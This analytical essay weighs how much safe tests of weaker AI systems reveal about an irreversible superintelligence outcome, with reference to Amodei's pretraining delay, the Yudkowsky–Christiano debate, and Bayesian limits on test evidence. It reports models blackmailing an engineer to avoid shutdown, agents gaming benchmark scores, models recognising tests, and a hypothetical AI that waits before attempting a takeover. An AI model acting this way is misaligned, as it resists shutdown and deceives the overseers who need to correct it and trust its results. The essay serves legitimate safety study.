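On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his reasons, which were mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who steals a copy can run it. Better security is worth a delay partly because theft is irreversible, since the company cannot take back a stolen copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

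The delay fits Amodei's general view of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. He writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

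The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. He agrees that careless developers could make matters much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The promise to stop also depends on convincing evidence of danger arriving before a system takes over, because nobody will be able to keep the promise afterwards.

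A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's decision not to stop alone. The reader supposed that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 per cent if a less careful company does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The argument holds only if a rival would take Anthropic's place and is less careful. Other companies could reason in the same way about Anthropic, and then none of them would stop. The argument also does not apply to a pause that binds all the companies, because neither figure describes that case.

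Another reader wondered whether the delay was real, since a company might pause between training runs anyway. A third answered that if a company faked a pause after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose it. Even a real pause in one stage of training may not slow AI much, because researchers keep working with existing models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the effects of the six-week delay and of a second measure, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first.

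| Measure | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day waiting period, applied to every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months later, and about 3.5 to 5 months later |

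A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks they slightly understate the effect of the six-week delay. They also measure only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic still gets six weeks to improve its security before it trains the next model, which could matter even if those capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

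By Bostrom's measure, a three-day delay would do relatively little harm. If it postponed the benefits of superintelligence by three days, at most about 510,000 lives would be lost, and it would save more of the people now alive than that if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. They think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A ten-year delay could lead to the loss of up to about 620 million lives and would have to reduce the risk by about 7.5 points to save as many. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and expects ten years of research to halve it would accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent would not, unless they also counted future generations.

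## How much evidence safe AI tests give about an irreversible outcome

Whether a ten-year delay is justified depends on how likely a superintelligence is to be fatal. Launching one to find out could itself be fatal, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems. Its value depends on transfer, the extent to which a result from a safe, small test holds in the case that matters. Transfer is a small problem in an n-of-1 trial, because the patient goes on to take the same tablets for the same illness. It is a bigger problem for an AI developer, who tests one system and then relies on a more capable one.

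### A probe that passed its tests on Earth

Yudkowsky's main example of failed transfer, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million. It launched in September 1992, eight years after NASA approved the mission. NASA lost contact with it three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour during eleven months of weightlessness, and that the vapours had collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

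Engineers can spin a probe in a centrifuge to imitate a launch and put it in a vacuum chamber to imitate space, but neither test reproduces eleven months of slow leaking without gravity. NASA also knew the relevant physics, and a fuel system is simple compared with a large computer program. Yudkowsky concludes that knowledge and testing this good did not make the mission any less new. Developers understand the inside of an AI model far less than NASA understood the probe, so he thinks they are much less likely to get a superintelligence right by testing weaker systems.

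Like Yudkowsky's other cases, this one gives little evidence of how often such failures happen, and he grants that NASA's methods succeed more often than not. His argument therefore depends mostly on his further claim that the gap between today's AI and a superintelligence is much wider than the gap between a vacuum chamber and space.

He uses another analogy for a difference between tests and the real case that no better laboratory could remove. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't reveal whether they would steal a billion. An honest borrower and a patient thief would both repay the ten dollars, so the repayment has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The person's character and abilities are the same whether the loan is ten dollars or a billion, and only what they stand to gain differs. Similarly, an AI that would take over if it could has no reason to try while it is sure to fail. In any test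 that people are certain to survive, a takeover attempt would be sure to fail, so the test differs from the real case in at least that respect.

People usually entrust someone with billions only after watching how that person manages smaller sums. But they also rely on auditors and courts, which would still exist after a theft and might not after an AI takeover.

### Learning something and learning enough

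Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about it beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and see which remedies work. They can also set standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they cannot yet meet, and measure their progress. They can even study deception in advance, although it would hide other problems. If they solve it, they can go on to study those problems, which hardly matter otherwise.

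Like Kraus, Christiano sees no good reason to expect a sharp break between weak and strong systems. Developers keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so what they learn at each step only has to hold for a slightly more intelligent system. He cites Yudkowsky's lost bet on the Higgs boson as a sign that Yudkowsky predicts the course of science badly.

Christiano's optimism is limited because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Ordinary failures may therefore not force them to solve it until it is too late. In other fields, a failure such as a bridge collapse settles disputes over the design. Christiano thinks this difference makes the problem much harder for institutions but only slightly harder for scientists. A company under commercial pressure could fail to collect the evidence even if it were available.

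Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, made a similar complaint in a comment on Christiano's post. He thought that talk of a first critical try played down how much people can learn from trial and error on noncritical tries. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay contains an answer to both men. NASA did learn from earlier probes, and the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them, but NASA had not learned enough. In the discussion under the essay, one of his defenders compared the dispute to a painter who asks if she will sell enough pictures to pay the rent and is told that selling pictures brings in money, which doesn't answer her question.

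That is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky meant, but it makes the dispute one about quantities, and the essay contains none. Marks made this point when he returned to the discussion in 2026. He now thinks there will be several critical tries, one at each new level of capability, until either a catastrophe occurs or people hand the problem to AI systems that can manage it. The chance of catastrophe at each level depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they use it and how closely those systems resemble the next ones.

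Suppose there are five such levels, each with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 41 per cent. If work on weaker systems halves the danger at each level, the chance falls to 23 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how Marks can accept that failure would be irreversible and still expect earlier work to make a large difference. Someone who thinks the work removes only a hundredth of the danger would still put the chance at nearly 41 per cent.

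### The complaint that nobody can test predictions of doom

If evidence from weak systems counts for little, people who predict a catastrophe may never face a result that proves them wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The book's theory is that present training methods produce AI systems with strange goals, which would kill everyone as a side effect once they had the power. Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about earlier systems, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they find no prediction that could fail. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity.

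Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers train a model over and over until it behaves that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could lead a person to share food, but nobody takes such a plot seriously without specific evidence.

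People eat a co-worker's cookies because long experience with co-workers gives them a low prior that the cookies are poisoned. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences, so the analogy works only for readers who already think that hidden hostile goals are rare in AI systems.

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to counting evidence in only one direction. To support its theory, the book's online appendix lists cases of bad behaviour, including models that blackmailed people in tests and cheated at programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues object that humans do all these things, so the cases fit human-like motives better than alien ones. If seeing blackmail makes danger more probable, seeing none must make it less probable, because the average posterior equals the prior.

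Good behaviour in a safe test may make danger only slightly less probable. Suppose 20 per cent of dangerous systems misbehave visibly while they are weak, and 5 per cent of safe ones do. Visible misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of danger, and good behaviour has a ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, in favour of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore, without contradiction, give much more weight to a blackmail attempt than to a thousand polite answers, but they must give the polite answers some weight.

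When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter defended the pessimists by pointing out that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand that only empirical evidence should count, but anticipating the demand doesn't meet it. A better reply is that the difficulty applies to both sides. If optimists and pessimists both expect weak systems to be mostly friendly, observing friendly weak systems can't show which side is right. A claim can also be true even if nobody can check it in time. But great confidence in such a claim should arouse suspicion, whether it is Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster or someone else's near-certainty that all will be well.

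### The most that a doubtful test can prove

The strength of the evidence a safe test gives about an irreversible outcome depends heavily on how well its results transfer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe AI system passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 18. Someone who had thought the system 50 per cent likely to be safe would now think it about 95 per cent likely.

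Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the test is irrelevant to the critical system, the one that could take over. If it is irrelevant, a dangerous system passes as often as a safe one, 90 per cent of the time. The overall probability that a dangerous system passes is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90, or 47.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio drops to 90/47.5, or about 1.9, so a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50 per cent to only 65 per cent.

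More tests of the same kind hardly help. Call the chance that the test is irrelevant *q*, the pass rate of a safe system *s* and that of a dangerous system, on a relevant test, *d*. After *n* passes in a row, the likelihood ratio is

*s*ⁿ / (*q* × *s*ⁿ + (1 − *q*) × *d*ⁿ)

Dividing the top and bottom by *s*ⁿ gives

1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × (*d*/*s*)ⁿ)

Here *d*/*s* is 5/90, and raising it to higher powers soon brings it close to zero. The ratio therefore approaches 1/*q* but can never exceed it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the test is irrelevant, the limit is 2, however many times the system passes and however good the test would be if it were relevant. Repeating the test removes the effect of luck on a single result but cannot make an irrelevant test relevant.

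| Chance that the test is irrelevant | Ratio after 1 pass | Ratio after 3 passes | Cap | Highest probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 5,832 | None | Close to 100% |
| 1% | 15.4 | 98 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 9.98 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 52.6% |

Whether such a result is good enough depends on the action threshold. Suppose waiting a year would settle whether the system was safe. At most 0.75 per cent of the people now alive would die during the delay, so by the formula used for the dam, launching now is better only if the probability of safety is above 1/1.0075, or 99.3 per cent. A real year of research would settle less, which lowers the threshold, but 99 per cent is a reasonable round figure for someone who expects to use the year well.

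A person who starts at 50 per cent confidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 99 per cent. No number of passed tests can supply that ratio unless the chance that the tests are irrelevant is about 1 per cent or less. A person who starts at 90 per cent needs a ratio of only 11, and can tolerate a 9 per cent chance of irrelevance. But most of that person's confidence comes from the prior, which is what optimists and pessimists dispute.

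The cap applies only to passed tests. With the same 50 per cent chance of irrelevance, a dangerous system fails 52.5 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent, so a failure is 5.25 times as likely from a dangerous system. One failure raises an even chance of danger to 84 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent. A safe test of doubtful relevance can therefore be well worth running, because it can give a strong reason to stop even though it can never give a strong reason to proceed.

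Developers can raise the cap by running tests that would be irrelevant for different reasons. If two kinds of test each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being irrelevant, there is a 25 per cent chance that both are and that a dangerous system would pass them anyway, so the cap is 4. Seven such kinds would raise it to 128. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that some common cause makes all seven irrelevant, the cap falls to about 9. One such cause is a model that can recognise tests, which spoils them as an unblinded patient spoils a drug trial. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a model that seems to have done this.

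Christiano's point about gradual training amounts to a claim that *q* is small. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, test results from the old one should hold for the new one, and where they do not, developers will usually find out while the failure is still harmless. Yudkowsky uses the patient thief to argue that one of the steps is different. At some point a takeover begins to have a good chance of success, and a system that has been waiting for this may change its behaviour even though its abilities have barely grown.

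How much safe tests reveal depends mainly on whether AI systems would wait to deceive people until they could do it well. Marks suggested in his original comment that they might try earlier, which would give developers clumsy attempts to learn from. Christiano adds that training rewards impressive work, so it selects against systems that hold back their abilities. That makes hidden abilities less likely, but it does less to rule out a system that shows all its abilities and conceals only what it would do with more power.

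### Experiments on training that carries over

Researchers can measure transfer between the systems they have, but not to a superintelligence. Anthropic did so after finding that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Marks, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude.

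Kutasov and colleagues first trained on the problem directly. They had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the test, kept only the responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing brought the rate down to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1 per cent. But the models trained in this way did no better on audits covering other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

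They then tried conversations in which the user faced a moral dilemma and asked the AI for advice. These were quite unlike the test, in which the AI has to act for itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) improved results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The resulting model also did better on the wider audit.

The two models had almost the same score on the blackmail test but behaved differently elsewhere, so no one could have told from the scores alone which had improved more deeply. In terms of the calculation, training on the test had raised the chance that a pass was irrelevant. The same thing happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations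 far from its training.

Other remedies also carried over to tests unlike the training. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of these texts resembled the test. The benefit survived a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

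Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested transfer more systematically. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and saw how it scored on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The researchers hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents.

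On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the hidden benchmark. The improvement held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In long conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models did better on almost every failure. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the gain did not generalise. This agrees with the calculation about several kinds of test, since a method that improves several benchmarks is less likely to be exploiting a peculiarity of one.

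In another trial, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours the best result scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full training. If people are to hand alignment research to AI systems, as Christiano and Marks hope, results like this will need to hold over much larger gaps in capability.

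The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, much as the patient is tempted to keep testing until the treatment is ahead. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, so agents that tried harder might evade the monitors more often.

The most serious limit is that the agents could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to be new in more capable systems, or too minor in weak ones for anyone to have built a benchmark, which leaves an agent with nothing to optimise. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The vapour in the Mars Observer's feed lines was an unmeasured failure, since it became dangerous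 only after months of conditions that no one had reproduced.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict each new model's failures from what developers know about the previous generation. A record of such predictions would be direct evidence about transfer, but would build up slowly. By the rule of three, 30 correct predictions in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent, which would cap the likelihood ratio at about 10. Raising the cap to 100 would take about 300 correct predictions, and no company has trained that many generations of models. All of these predictions would also be about steps between systems that could not take over.

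Results reported by Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, are less favourable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict the two experiments, because Chen and colleagues selected their methods by how well they carried over to several benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data before they found one that generalised well. Researchers seem able to achieve transfer for a known failure when they work at it, but they cannot assume it will happen.

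Lindsey also reports a change that could weaken the evidence as models improve. Researchers learn a good deal about a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore be useful for checking weak models but least informative about the strongest ones. Lindsey's team wants to inspect the models' internal activity directly, which might replace some of the information that written reasoning used to provide.

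In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned, and would find it hard to choose between the considered values of his favourite Claude model and those of an average person. Barnett and colleagues would count the good behaviour of current models as a reason for optimism. Hubinger doubts that it will hold for much more capable systems, and remains very worried about future ones.

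### Errors that developers could still correct

AI agents in use also provide evidence, because they meet conditions that no tester thought of. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. One case involved removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In October the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had by then published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

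People survived these errors and could study them, as Christiano and Marks would expect. The errors have an advantage over laboratory tests because the agents were doing real work in situations that nobody had designed to tempt them. They are also failures, which are informative even when it is doubtful that the results carry over to other situations. When a company publishes an error, other companies can learn from it without making it themselves, much as K.J.'s treatment may help the next child.

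But OpenAI did not discover or disclose two of the incidents it rated critical until months later. The longer incidents take to come to light, the more of them are undiscovered at any moment. To use invented figures, if serious incidents happened three times a month and took three months on average to come to light, about nine would be undiscovered at any moment. A company that learns in October about a failure in June can still repair it, unless the system is capable of taking over. In that case, the company would need the warning before the system was able to act on the fault.

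Like the recorded deaths among self-experimenters, the published cases don't show how often agents misbehave. The number of reports may rise because agents are getting worse, because more people use them or because the company is looking harder.

What the incidents teach about a later system depends on how developers respond to them. A company can block the particular action that caused the trouble, and the agents will then pass any test for that action. Kutasov and colleagues found, in the case of blackmail, that this can leave the wider fault in place. Finding the cause takes longer, and a company has little commercial reason to do it if its product already works well enough to sell. Christiano worried about this institutional problem. Months without a repetition after a repair can raise confidence in the system only so far, because a dangerous system could also get through them if the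 repair had removed only the symptom.
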